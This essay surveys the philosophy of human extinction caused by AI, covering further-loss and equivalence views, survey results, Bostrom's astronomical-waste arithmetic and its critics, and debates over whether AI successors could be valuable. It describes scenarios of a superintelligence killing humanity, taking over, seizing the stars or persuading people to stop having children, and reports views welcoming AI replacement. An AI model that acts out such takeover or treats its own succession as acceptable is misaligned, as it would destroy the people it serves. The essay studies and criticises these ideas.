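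Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or early deaths. People disagree mostly about the state of being extinct, and Torres sorts their views into three groups. Equivalence views hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the process of going extinct. Further-loss views hold that the absence of people is an additional loss. Pro-extinctionist views hold that a world without people would be better.

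Two of Torres's scenarios for how a superintelligence might end humanity show how the views differ. The AI might kill everyone with drones and diseases, or it might persuade everyone, with good arguments and no coercion, to stop having children, so that humanity dies out peacefully over about 120 years.

| | AI kills everyone violently | AI persuades everyone to stop having children |
|---|---|---|
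| Equivalence views | Extremely bad, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad |
| Further-loss views | Extremely bad, and the loss of everything that would have followed may be even worse | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist views | The killing is very bad, but the world is better once it is over | Good |

The total view is a further-loss view, and Narveson's is an equivalence view. In 2013 the philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues wrote that the worst thing about extinction would be the absence of future generations, which would be far worse than billions of painful deaths.

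Most pro-extinctionists oppose killing. David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, thinks the only acceptable route to extinction is for people to stop having children. A small group called the Gaia Liberation Front is an exception and has called for someone to exterminate humanity with engineered diseases for the sake of the environment.

If an AI killed everyone instantly and painlessly, people who hold equivalence views might disagree about whether this was bad. Followers of the ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus think death doesn't harm the person who dies, so they might see nothing bad in it. Most others would say the victims had lost the rest of their lives.

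Torres mostly favours an equivalence view but thinks that going extinct could be worse than the number of deaths alone would make it. In an ordinary disaster, people can comfort themselves that it isn't the end of the world. If they knew everyone was about to die, including their children and everyone who might remember them, they might feel a despair that other disasters don't cause.

On equivalence views, this is a limited reason to treat the last deaths as special, and it is strongest if the end is slow. An AI that hunted the survivors for ten years would cause far more of this despair than one that killed everyone in a second. On further-loss views, the speed would matter much less, because the lost future would be the same.

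Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* claims that arguments from many ethical views support taking existential risks much more seriously. That is plausible for an AI that might kill everyone, since all but a few fringe views condemn the killing. But they disagree about how much worse it would be if the AI also killed the last 1 per cent of people.

### What most people think

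Parfit guessed that most people would disagree with him, and *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested this. In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, 78 per cent said human extinction would be bad. The total view also implies that the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, but participants were close to neutral on this, with an average answer of 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7.

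In the main experiment, 1,251 people in Britain ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills 100 per cent. The researchers used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 per cent to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe as best and 100 per cent as worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent or between 80 and 100 per cent. The researchers counted those who chose the latter as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

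Each participant saw one of five versions of the question:

- the basic version
- a version about zebras instead of people
- a version in which the catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them
- a version with a reminder that humanity could have a long future if some people survive
- a "utopia" version, in which humanity recovers if anyone survives and then has a very long future without war, crime or sadness

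The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They also gave the basic and utopia versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table shows the share of each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

| | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
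| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right that most people would disagree with him. Schubert and colleagues think this is partly because people focus on the victims. More participants found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, or when people were sterilised and nobody died, although the sterilisation effect was not statistically significant in the US sample. The researchers also think people tend to overlook the long-term consequences unless someone mentions them.

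The reminder may have done more than draw attention to the future, because it also included the possibility that survivors might recover. Some people who saw the basic version may have assumed that a catastrophe on that scale would finish civilisation anyway. They could share Parfit's values and still disagree with him about the two wars. The utopia version guarantees both recovery and a wonderful future. Responses to it show that most people accept Parfit's conclusion if they can be sure of his hidden premise, but nobody can be sure of it in reality.

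The figures might also be lower with Parfit's original numbers, because his smaller catastrophe kills 99 times as many people as the additional deaths in the larger one, compared with four times as many in the experiment. The table also leaves out people who ranked the three outcomes in a different order. They were 17 per cent of the British participants and about a third of the Oxford students who saw the basic version.

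People who scored higher on a test of resisting intuitive answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The researchers suggest that more people might agree with Parfit if they thought carefully. This is possible, but the experiment didn't test whether further thought changes anyone's mind. The 86 per cent figure for specialists doesn't show this either, since people who already find extinction uniquely bad are probably more likely to take up the cause.

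The US and Oxford samples were replications by the same team. A later study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), asked related questions but didn't repeat the comparison. In two US samples and one Chinese sample, between 66 and 70 per cent of people said extinction within about a century would be bad, between 6 and 10 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The reasons people endorsed most strongly for thinking it bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. So people seem to care about the future, even if they don't think it outweighs billions of deaths.

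They also don't put preventing extinction first. In one of the US samples, participants ranked it sixth out of eight priorities, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In a separate experiment, Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be society's top priority. The median answer was 20 per cent. Among people who had first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million, the median was 9.5 per cent. But they were no more willing than the others to put preventing extinction ahead of present needs such as healthcare and education.

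## The value of the lost future: astronomical waste

On the total view, if the survivors of a catastrophe would recover, even a future of 10,000 years on Earth is enough to make the last deaths matter most. But humanity's descendants might last far longer and settle other stars, and Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate how many lives would then be at stake.

### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom points out in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that stars are burning with nobody using their energy, which an advanced civilisation could use to support people with good lives. Each year humanity takes to reach that stage, some of the energy is lost for good, along with the lives it could have supported.

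Bostrom considers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumes that it contains about ten trillion (10¹³) stars and that an average star could support ten billion (10¹⁰) biological humans. Future people might also be computer simulations. He cites an estimate that a planet-sized computer using a star's energy could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and another that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. One star could then power 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵ simulated minds. The table shows the results of multiplying these figures, assuming that each life lasts a century.

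| | Biological people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People per star | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁵ |
| Lives lost per century of delay | 10²³ | 10³⁸ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | More than 10¹³ | About 10²⁹ |

The fourth row is the third divided by about three billion, the number of seconds in a century. Even on the lower estimate, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives, over a thousand times the number of people alive today.

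Both numbers depend on technology that nobody has built, and the higher one also depends on simulated people being conscious. Bostrom thinks the exact figures don't matter as long as they are huge. He also thinks the argument works for anyone, utilitarian or not, who believes that good lives add up and that a life counts no less because many others exist or because it comes later.

### Why extinction matters more than delay

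Bostrom concludes that humanity should not develop technology as fast as possible, even if each second of delay loses ten trillion lives. Going too fast might cause extinction, which would lose the whole future, while delay loses only a small part of it.

To see how he compares the two, imagine that a settled universe would produce the same value, *v*, every year for *T* years. A delay of *d* years loses *v* × *d*. Lowering the chance of extinction by an amount *p* gains *p* × *v* × *T* on average. The two are equal when *d* = *p* × *T*. If the future would last a billion years, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of:

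0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years = 10 million years

Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom estimates that a utilitarian should accept a delay of over 10 million years in colonizing space to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. He concludes that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four". Bostrom uses "astronomical waste" to mean the value lost through delay, but people now often use it to mean the value lost through extinction, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*.

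In his 2013 paper, Bostrom shows that the number of future lives is large even if people never leave the Earth. If a billion people live here at any one time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth a hundred million (10⁸) lives on average.

Bostrom's estimate rises to at least 10⁵² lives if it includes space settlement and simulated minds. Even if this estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, he calculates that lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10²⁰ lives. Multiplying his figures gives 10³⁰, which is ten billion times larger, but his conclusion is the same with either number.

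He sums up the practical advice in a rule he calls "maxipok", to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it only as a rule of thumb for people trying to benefit humanity as a whole, and accepts that there are other moral aims.

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond existential risk*, object that maxipok treats almost every future as either close to worthless or close to the best possible. In an example from Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a new world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make the whole future 5 per cent less valuable. Maxipok favours creating the government, even though doing so would reduce the future's expected value from 99 per cent of its full value to 95 per cent.

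### The last few thousand survivors

On Bostrom's figures, if the last survivors of a disaster would have rebuilt, almost all the loss from extinction comes from their deaths. Suppose a disaster leaves 5,000 people alive, and their descendants are certain to rebuild but take 10,000 years to do so. If humanity would otherwise have had Bostrom's billion years on Earth, the disaster kills about 8.3 billion people and the delay prevents another 100 billion lives. If something then kills the 5,000, almost 10¹⁶ more lives are lost, about 90,000 times as many.

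As in Parfit's comparison, this depends on the survivors' chance of recovering, which might be tiny after an AI takeover. But even a one in a million chance of regaining control and then enjoying the full billion years would make their survival worth 10¹⁰ lives on average, more than the AI had already killed. Someone who accepts Bostrom's arithmetic would therefore go to great lengths to hide a few thousand people from an AI, even with almost no hope that it would help, unless they distrust such small probabilities.

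### An AI that spreads through space

If a pandemic killed every human, another intelligent species, perhaps from Earth, could still use the stars. Bostrom thinks such a species would be less likely to evolve if the great apes died out too, but his arithmetic implies that even a long delay would be a fairly small loss. If the species took 50 million years to evolve, the delay would take up only 5 per cent of a billion-year future.

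An AI that controlled the Earth could prevent any such species from taking humanity's place. If it also spread through space, it would use resources that civilisations elsewhere might have wanted. Extinction caused by such an AI could therefore be worse than extinction caused by a pandemic. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that, after a pandemic, another species would eventually make as good use of the stars as humanity would have. The pandemic would then destroy 80 per cent of the expected value of the future, while the AI would destroy all of it.

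This assumes that the AI wants to expand and that nothing it builds has any value of its own. The loss also doesn't depend on whether the AI kills everyone. If it left a million people in peace on Earth but took the rest of the galaxy, a later civilisation still couldn't use those stars.

If other civilisations are common, they might stop the AI from taking very much. They might also settle much of space before humanity could reach it, which would leave humanity with less to lose. Bostrom limits his calculation to one supercluster partly because other civilisations are more likely to have reached more distant regions first.

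### If the danger never ends

In comparing delay with extinction, Bostrom assumes that humanity will probably last for a very long time if it survives the present danger. David Thorstad questions this because continuing danger would probably make the future short.

Consider a constant yearly risk of extinction of 0.1 per cent. Humanity's chance of surviving the next *n* years is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37 per cent for a thousand years and about 1 in 22,000 for ten thousand. If we add up these chances for every future year, we get the number of years humanity can expect to last:

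0.999 + 0.999² + 0.999³ + … = 0.999 ÷ 0.001 = 999 years

With a population of one billion, as Bostrom assumes, that is about ten billion lives instead of 10¹⁶, a million times fewer. The table shows how the expected future changes with the risk.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Expected future | Expected lives, with a billion people at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 14% | 500 years | 5 billion |
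| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 1,000 years | 10 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 10,000 years | 100 billion |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 1 million years | 10 trillion |
| None for a billion years | 100% | 1 billion years | 10,000 trillion |

A constant extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year would also leave the 5,000 survivors only a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting the 10,000 years they needed to rebuild. The first disaster would then have destroyed nearly all the expected future, so their deaths would add little to the loss.

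In Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, the risk is 20 per cent per century, close to Ord's estimate for the next hundred years. The whole future is then worth only about four times as much as one century. Eliminating all of this century's risk would add the value of just one more century, because the same danger returns in the next. (Turning certain extinction this century into certain survival would be worth five.)

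Thorstad finds that even if the future gets better, with more people living better lives, reducing existential risk may have only modest value if the risk stays high. In one of his examples, the value of each century grows with the square of its distance from now, so that the tenth is worth a hundred times the present one. If every century carries a 20 per cent risk, cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent adds less than five times the value of the present century. If the risk per century is 0.2 per cent, the same proportional cut adds almost 50,000 times that value. So people who think humanity is in great danger have less reason to think that reducing the danger is astronomically valuable, unless they expect the danger to pass.

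Many of them do expect the risk to fall. According to the "time of perils" hypothesis, it is high now because technology has advanced faster than our ability to control it, but will soon drop to a low level if we survive. If the risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries and 1 in 10,000 per century after that, Thorstad's model makes the future worth about 6,400 centuries, compared with four if the risk stays at 20 per cent. Eliminating this century's risk would add about 1,600 more. Thorstad thinks there is little support for the hypothesis.

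AI could make it more plausible, since a superintelligence with good goals might prevent wars, stop engineered diseases and control other AI systems. But people would have to build one safely and then, as Cappelen and colleagues warned, keep control of every later generation of AI.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, also argues that Bostrom's "millionth of a percentage point" sounds much smaller than it is. For humanity to have even that chance (10⁻⁸) of lasting a billion years, the risk would have to average less than about two in a million per century, around 100,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for this century. People today may be able to reduce the risk over the next century or two, but it is hard to see how they could keep it that low for a billion years.

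A defender of Bostrom could reply that people today don't have to do this if later centuries will be safe anyway. In that case, reducing this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ gains 10⁻⁸ of the whole future. So this objection, like the previous one, depends mostly on whether the danger will pass.

Thorstad also objects that Bostrom counts how many people the Earth could support, not how many are likely to live. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere. Thorstad cites a projection that, if they settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. That is hundreds of thousands of times fewer than 10¹⁶. Birth rates might recover over such a long period, and they wouldn't limit the number of simulated people, whom Thorstad leaves out.

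If the projection is right, the deaths before the last few thousand matter much more. Thorstad cites research suggesting that a large war or famine in the next few decades could prevent between a hundredth and a tenth as many future lives as extinction would. In Bostrom's example, the fraction was about one in 90,000.

### Do present actions have lasting effects?

Even if the future is enormous, people today may have very little influence over it. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, tests whether this undermines longtermism, the view that what we should do now depends mainly on the very long-run future. He compares spending a million dollars to provide 10,000 years of healthy life to people today with spending it to slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years.

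The effect of the second choice might not last. If spending the money prevents extinction in 2100 but something else kills everyone in 2300, most of the benefit disappears. It is also possible that if humanity dies out in 2100, another species might later fill the same part of space, so our survival would have made little difference in the long run.

Tarsney represents both possibilities as a constant yearly chance, *r*, that some event cancels the effect. He also assumes that after a thousand years humanity begins to spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. As Thorstad presents the model, the expected value of the spending is:

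*p* × ∫ [*v*ₑ + *v*ₛ × *n*(*st*)] *e*^(−*rt*) d*t*

Here *p* is how much the spending raises the chance of survival, *v*ₑ is the value of life on Earth, and *v*ₛ is the value of settling one star, which Tarsney sets at 5 per cent of *v*ₑ. The term *n*(*st*) is the number of stars humanity has reached after *t* years at speed *s*, and *e*^(−*rt*) is the chance that nothing has cancelled the effect by then.

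The spending on survival is the better option if *r* is below about 0.000135 a year, or a little over 1 per cent per century. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, Tarsney considers this threshold to be towards the higher end of the plausible values for *r*, so the result suggests, though not conclusively, that longtermism survives the objection.

The model is very sensitive to its assumptions. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time, so a tenfold reduction in *r* increases the value of the spending by a factor of about 10,000. Thorstad thinks settlers would spend about a thousand years developing each new planet before moving on, which would reduce their average speed to 0.5 per cent of the speed of light. They would then have reached 8,000 times fewer stars by any given date. To compensate, *r* would have to be almost ten times lower, at about 0.15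 per cent per century.

If an AI took over and spread through space, the effect of losing control would be unusually permanent, because no later species could make up for the loss by settling the same stars. But this doesn't establish whether spending a million dollars today would change the chance of such a takeover, which is the other half of Tarsney's question.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

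Tarsney finds a strong case for longtermism if people should simply maximise expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. But on some plausible views about the future, the case depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical benefits. He calls these probabilities "Pascalian", after Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven was a good reason to believe in God.

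Émile Torres's Truthdig article *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* uses a thought experiment called "Pascal's mugging" to explain the problem. A mugger threatens to torture trillions of people in a parallel universe unless you give him $5. He is almost certainly lying, but you can't be sure. If you multiply the tiny probability that he is telling the truth by trillions of victims, you may find that you should pay. Most people think this shows something is wrong with the calculation, though philosophers disagree about what.

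Torres uses the example against those who say we should worry about an AI apocalypse however unlikely it is. But the estimates aren't tiny. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who were among the more sceptical participants, gave a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. That amounts to more than 30 million expected deaths among people alive today, which is reason enough to take the risk seriously even without counting future people.

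The objection is stronger against some claims about what to do. One person's donation might change the risk by far less than a millionth of a percentage point, and it could just as easily make things worse. The argument for hiding 5,000 people who have a one in a million chance of defeating an AI is also Pascalian. Without some limit on this kind of reasoning, even the most fanciful rescue plan could outweigh the practical ones if the future it might save were large enough.

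### Bostrom's argument for accepting some risk

Bostrom's 2003 conclusion that safety should come before speed assumes the total view. A person-affecting view gives less reason to wait, since a delay of ten million years would not benefit anyone alive today.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what would be best for people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die unless someone finds a way to stop ageing. A superintelligence might do this within their lifetimes, or it might kill them all.

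In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. If a superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live for another 1,400 years on average, since they would still have accidents. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone instead, launching it immediately raises life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97 per cent

The result depends on the enormous gain in lifespan. If superintelligence extended people's remaining lives from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33 per cent.

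People could also wait while researchers made the technology safer, and Bostrom gives a formula for the best time to launch. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best time is after about nine years, when launching would still have a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone. After that, people would lose more years of life to other causes of death during another year of waiting than the extra safety work would save.

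In his more detailed models, people value distant years less or dislike gambling with their lives, which usually makes longer waits worthwhile. He also assumes that safety work goes fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it. In these models, it is often best to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says his paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In the preface to an online version, he explains that he left out a planned analysis focused on existential risk because the paper was already long. In a reply to a reader, he said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, though it might be one part of a more plausible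 view.

Bostrom's 2026 paper uses numbers to develop part of his earlier argument, so he hasn't simply changed his mind. He wrote in his 2003 paper that someone with a person-affecting view would have to balance the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age, and he made a similar point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

The two views differ mainly in how much harm they attribute to waiting. In the 2026 model, a living person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. Humanity's yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI might be 0.1 per cent or less. If a year of safety work would raise the chance of a good outcome from 90 to 91 per cent, someone concerned about humanity's whole future should wait, while someone concerned only about people now alive should launch.

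Even people who care about the whole future might eventually accept some risk, because waiting for perfect safety would make no sense if something else was likely to destroy humanity first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, assumes that humanity faces other dangers until it has superintelligence, and finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational.

Like other person-affecting reasoning, the 2026 model gives no special importance to the last survivors. Bostrom notes that we can replace the chance that everyone dies with the average share of people who die when the outcome isn't all or nothing. A 97 per cent chance of extinction then counts the same as the certain death of 97 per cent of humanity. On his 2003 reckoning, the two are very different, because about 250 million people would survive the second disaster and could rebuild.

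### Would nearly everyone be an acceptable price?

Critics of the astronomical waste argument often point to a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Somebody on Twitter asked him how many people could be allowed to die to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly anything a person can. According to Truthdig, he replied that there should be enough survivors in close contact to reproduce, with some to spare, and a sustainable food supply. As long as that was true, he wrote, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday".

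On Rodriguez's estimate that humans need a population of at most 1,000 to recover, this could mean accepting the deaths of more than 99.9999 per cent of humanity. Torres calls the answer "jaw-dropping" and blames the idea that it would be a tragedy if vast numbers of future digital people never existed. Torres thinks most people rightly don't care about this. Torres thinks we should care about extinction because we and everyone we love would die, which would also happen to nearly everyone if somebody carried out the trade.

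Yudkowsky's answer is less strange given his belief that AGI built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. If that were true, an alternative that killed all but 10,000 people would save 10,000 lives, even without counting future generations. But someone who put the chance at 10 per cent and counted only present lives would accept at most 830 million deaths to prevent it. To accept the deaths of nearly everyone, that person would also have to count the lost future. Yudkowsky's mention of the stars suggests that he does count it.

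Someone can think extinction would be vastly worse than any other disaster and still reject killing billions of people to prevent it. Under most moral views, a higher total value isn't enough to justify those deaths. Bostrom says his own rule is not "a principle of absolute validity". Anyone who killed billions to stop AGI, mistakenly believing it would kill everyone, would have caused the worst disaster in history for nothing.

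The trade might not work in any case. If the survivors rebuilt civilisation, their descendants could build AGI too, perhaps with no better idea of how to control it. The disaster would then only have delayed the danger. On Bostrom's arithmetic, the delay would justify the disaster only if it made the eventual outcome safer.

### The case that doesn't need the far future

Governments don't usually base their spending on people who might live in other galaxies. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only the present generation, already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now.

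When US agencies decide whether a safety rule is worthwhile, they typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. There are about 340 million Americans, so a programme that reduced the chance of everyone dying by a tenth of a percentage point would save 340,000 American lives on average, worth at least $3.4 trillion. The programme would be worth funding even if it cost hundreds of billions of dollars and nobody outside the United States contributed.

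This approach avoids Thorstad's objections, because it doesn't depend on how long humanity lasts afterwards. Thorstad applies them to an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the benefits of spending $250 billion to reduce biological risks by 1 per cent. They assumed that humanity would otherwise have a million more years, and found that each year of life saved would cost between 13 cents and $1,600. When Thorstad adds a 20 per cent risk of extinction per century from all causes, and assumes that the spending helps only in this century, the range becomes $250 to $3.1 million. By comparison, he estimates that the best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

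Cost-benefit analysis still requires someone to show that a programme would reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, or by any amount at all. Nobody can show this for human extinction by counting deaths before and after, as engineers can for a new seat-belt rule.

It also gives little support to the idea that the last deaths matter most. At $10 million each, the lives of the last 5,000 people on Earth would be worth $50 billion, less than a millionth of the value of the lives that an AI would already have taken.

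## Whether a future run by machines is a lost one

An AI that killed everyone might go on to build cities of its own and settle other planets, whereas a pandemic that killed everyone would leave no civilisation on Earth unless another intelligent species evolved. Anyone who applies Bostrom's calculation of astronomical waste to such an AI has to assume that the AI's civilisation would be worth almost nothing.

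Matthew Barnett, who wants AI to develop faster, rejects that assumption. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he contrasts an asteroid strike, which would leave a lifeless or barely habitable world, with a "catastrophe of replacement", in which AI takes the place humans might have had. He accepts that replacement would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but thinks intelligence from Earth could still spread through the universe.

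The contrast with a pandemic holds only if the AI no longer needs people. If it killed everyone before then, it would leave the Earth just as empty.

### The case for AI successors

Barnett gives his reasons more fully in an earlier post, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. He thinks consciousness is probably not rare. Many people believe that both humans and octopuses are conscious, though their last common ancestor was a simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different brains, it may not need anything unique to humans. He adds that most theories explain consciousness by how a brain processes information, and that a computer might process information in a similar way.

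Barnett also thinks a mind with odd goals could have a good life. An AI that longs for paperclips might enjoy making them, just as a person who longs for a luxury watch may enjoy getting one. He doesn't consider the desire for a watch much worthier than the desire for paperclips.

His third point is that few people want to create as many happy minds as possible. Most people spend their money mainly on themselves and their families, and would rather preserve a wilderness than cover it with data centres full of contented AIs. So on the total view, he argues, a human future might be no better than an AI one.

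One of Barnett's readers explained why the octopus example doesn't persuade everybody. Many people who expect disaster think of intelligence as the ability to steer the world towards a goal. They see joy and curiosity as things humans happen to want, not as parts of that ability, so they think a machine could have it without them. The reader thought this view was probably wrong, but the octopus example can't disprove it, because evolution produced both human and octopus brains and nobody knows whether training an AI has the same effect.

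Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training an AI by rewarding it), is more enthusiastic. Interviewed by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, he gave four reasons why AI or technologically enhanced humans will inevitably succeed us:

- Humanity has no single government or shared view of how to run the world.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
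- They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Even if all four claims are true, they only show that succession will happen. Sutton accepts that it could turn out badly. He thinks people should be proud anyway, because the universe is moving from living things that copy themselves without understanding how they work to designed, intelligent things. He says people can choose to regard AIs as their offspring. Patel replies that the Nazis were human too, and that if the next generation were going to be Nazis, we would worry about giving them power.

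The economist Robin Hanson also appeals to kinship in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, arguing that AIs are literally our descendants because they inherit human culture, though not our DNA. But he counts many things as descendants, including a self-copying computer virus, and thinks some deserve more support than others. One of his tests is how little a descendant hurts our other descendants. An AI that killed every living human would do very badly on this test, because it would kill all our children.

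Few people seem to welcome being replaced by machines. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier as saying that those who do are a small but very influential group, and names Google co-founder Larry Page as a possible member. In October 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader", a reference to the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace us.

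Others want humanity to have successors only if they can be among them. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by separate AIs but still hope that "posthumans" will take over from our species. These would be transformed versions of existing people, perhaps through mind uploading or merging with machines. A misaligned AI that killed everyone would ruin that plan too.

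### Is value narrow?

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Barnett that a mind doesn't have to be human, or run on a brain, to matter. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book, they say they would like humanity to share the universe with strange new minds one day, but they don't expect a misaligned superintelligence to create any minds worth having.

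People who think a future run by machines would be a lost one give two main reasons. A superintelligence might not be conscious. Even if it were, it probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds, because that is only one of a vast number of things it might want. It would need the stars for whatever it wanted instead, so it would prevent anyone else from using them to create a better future.

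Soares illustrates this with a parable. A superintelligence burns every human for fuel, takes apart the stars, and kills young alien civilisations along the way. It then fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows that satisfy odd drives left over from its training. No two puppets ever say the same thing, so the shows are very complex. But nobody is watching, and the AI had itself dismantled long ago to make room for more shows.

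Bostrom calls a similar future, in which machines create great wealth but nobody is conscious to enjoy it, "a Disneyland without children".

On the view that value is narrow, a good future needs several things at once, and losing one of them can ruin it. Suppose it needs minds that are conscious, happy, numerous, different from one another, and always making or discovering something new. If an AI that wasn't aiming for any of these had an even chance of producing each, independently of the others, it would produce all five only about 3 per cent of the time.

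The five probably aren't independent, though. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander notes that even an AI that cared only about paperclips would study physics to help it make more of them. It might have no use for music. An AI that learned from human books could also pick up several human interests together. Some people would say a billion happy but almost identical lives are still worth a great deal, in which case losing variety wouldn't ruin the future.

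### Christiano's middle position

Paul Christiano thinks some misaligned AIs would be good successors and others wouldn't. Barnett quotes him as an opponent because Christiano distrusts the feeling that we should be glad for our AI descendants whatever they do. He thinks people feel this way because they compare AIs with children, when it would be just as accurate to compare them with companies. For example, a computerised PepsiCo might spread across the galaxy maximising something loosely related to profit.

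He separates two questions that people often confuse: whether an AI deserves sympathy, for instance because it can suffer, and whether it would do good things with the universe. An AI might deserve kind treatment and still be a terrible ruler, just as a person might. He also worries that companies could make AIs very good at seeming sympathetic, so that anyone who doubted them would look like a monster.

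Christiano counts an AI as a good successor only if he would rather give it control than take a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. This test is demanding because, if extinction is worth nothing, the successor's future must be worth more than 90 per cent as much as a future with aligned AI.

To show that at least one misaligned AI could pass, he imagines simulating the evolution of life until a civilisation appears, then giving that civilisation control of the real world. Its people would have evolved much as we did, so he would expect them to be about as worthy as we are. He doubts that a small difference, such as a planet 10 per cent smaller than ours, would matter. He admits that this would be a hopeless way to build AI. One reader objected that we would be happy with these people only because their values would probably resemble ours,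 which makes them less of an exception than they seem.

When asked to guess, Christiano said misaligned AIs' own flourishing might make up for about 25 per cent of the value we would lose by failing to align AI. He thought that with more reflection he might lower this to zero or raise it above 90 per cent.

He would still much rather build aligned AI, because people could then hand over to a different kind of mind later if that seemed right. When a reader made a similar point, Barnett replied that waiting isn't neutral, because today's people will die of old age and leave the decision to their successors, and he sees nothing special about those successors being human. But humanity could still choose to create AI successors later if it survives, and it couldn't undo its replacement once it was extinct.

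### Three test cases

These views can seem more opposed than they are, because the people who hold them often have different machines in mind. The table applies the views to three kinds of AI that might outlive us.

| | An unconscious optimiser | Conscious AIs with alien aims | Conscious AIs that share much of human culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett | Worthless if only experience matters | Could be as valuable as a human future | Could be as valuable, and more likely than wholly alien AIs |
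| Sutton | Hard to say, since his argument doesn't mention consciousness | Offspring, if we choose to see them that way | Offspring, if we choose to see them that way |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A wasteland | Probably still a wasteland, because the AIs wouldn't create many flourishing minds | Potentially wonderful, but very unlikely to happen by accident |
| Christiano | A bad successor | Depends on their aims and origins | A more promising successor, but worth thinking about first |

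The first case, in which the machines are unconscious, is the least controversial. Barnett notes that some utilitarians care about satisfying preferences rather than about experience, so they might see value even in an unconscious AI getting what it wants. But a chess program wants to win only in a loose sense, and hardly anyone thinks winning is good for it.

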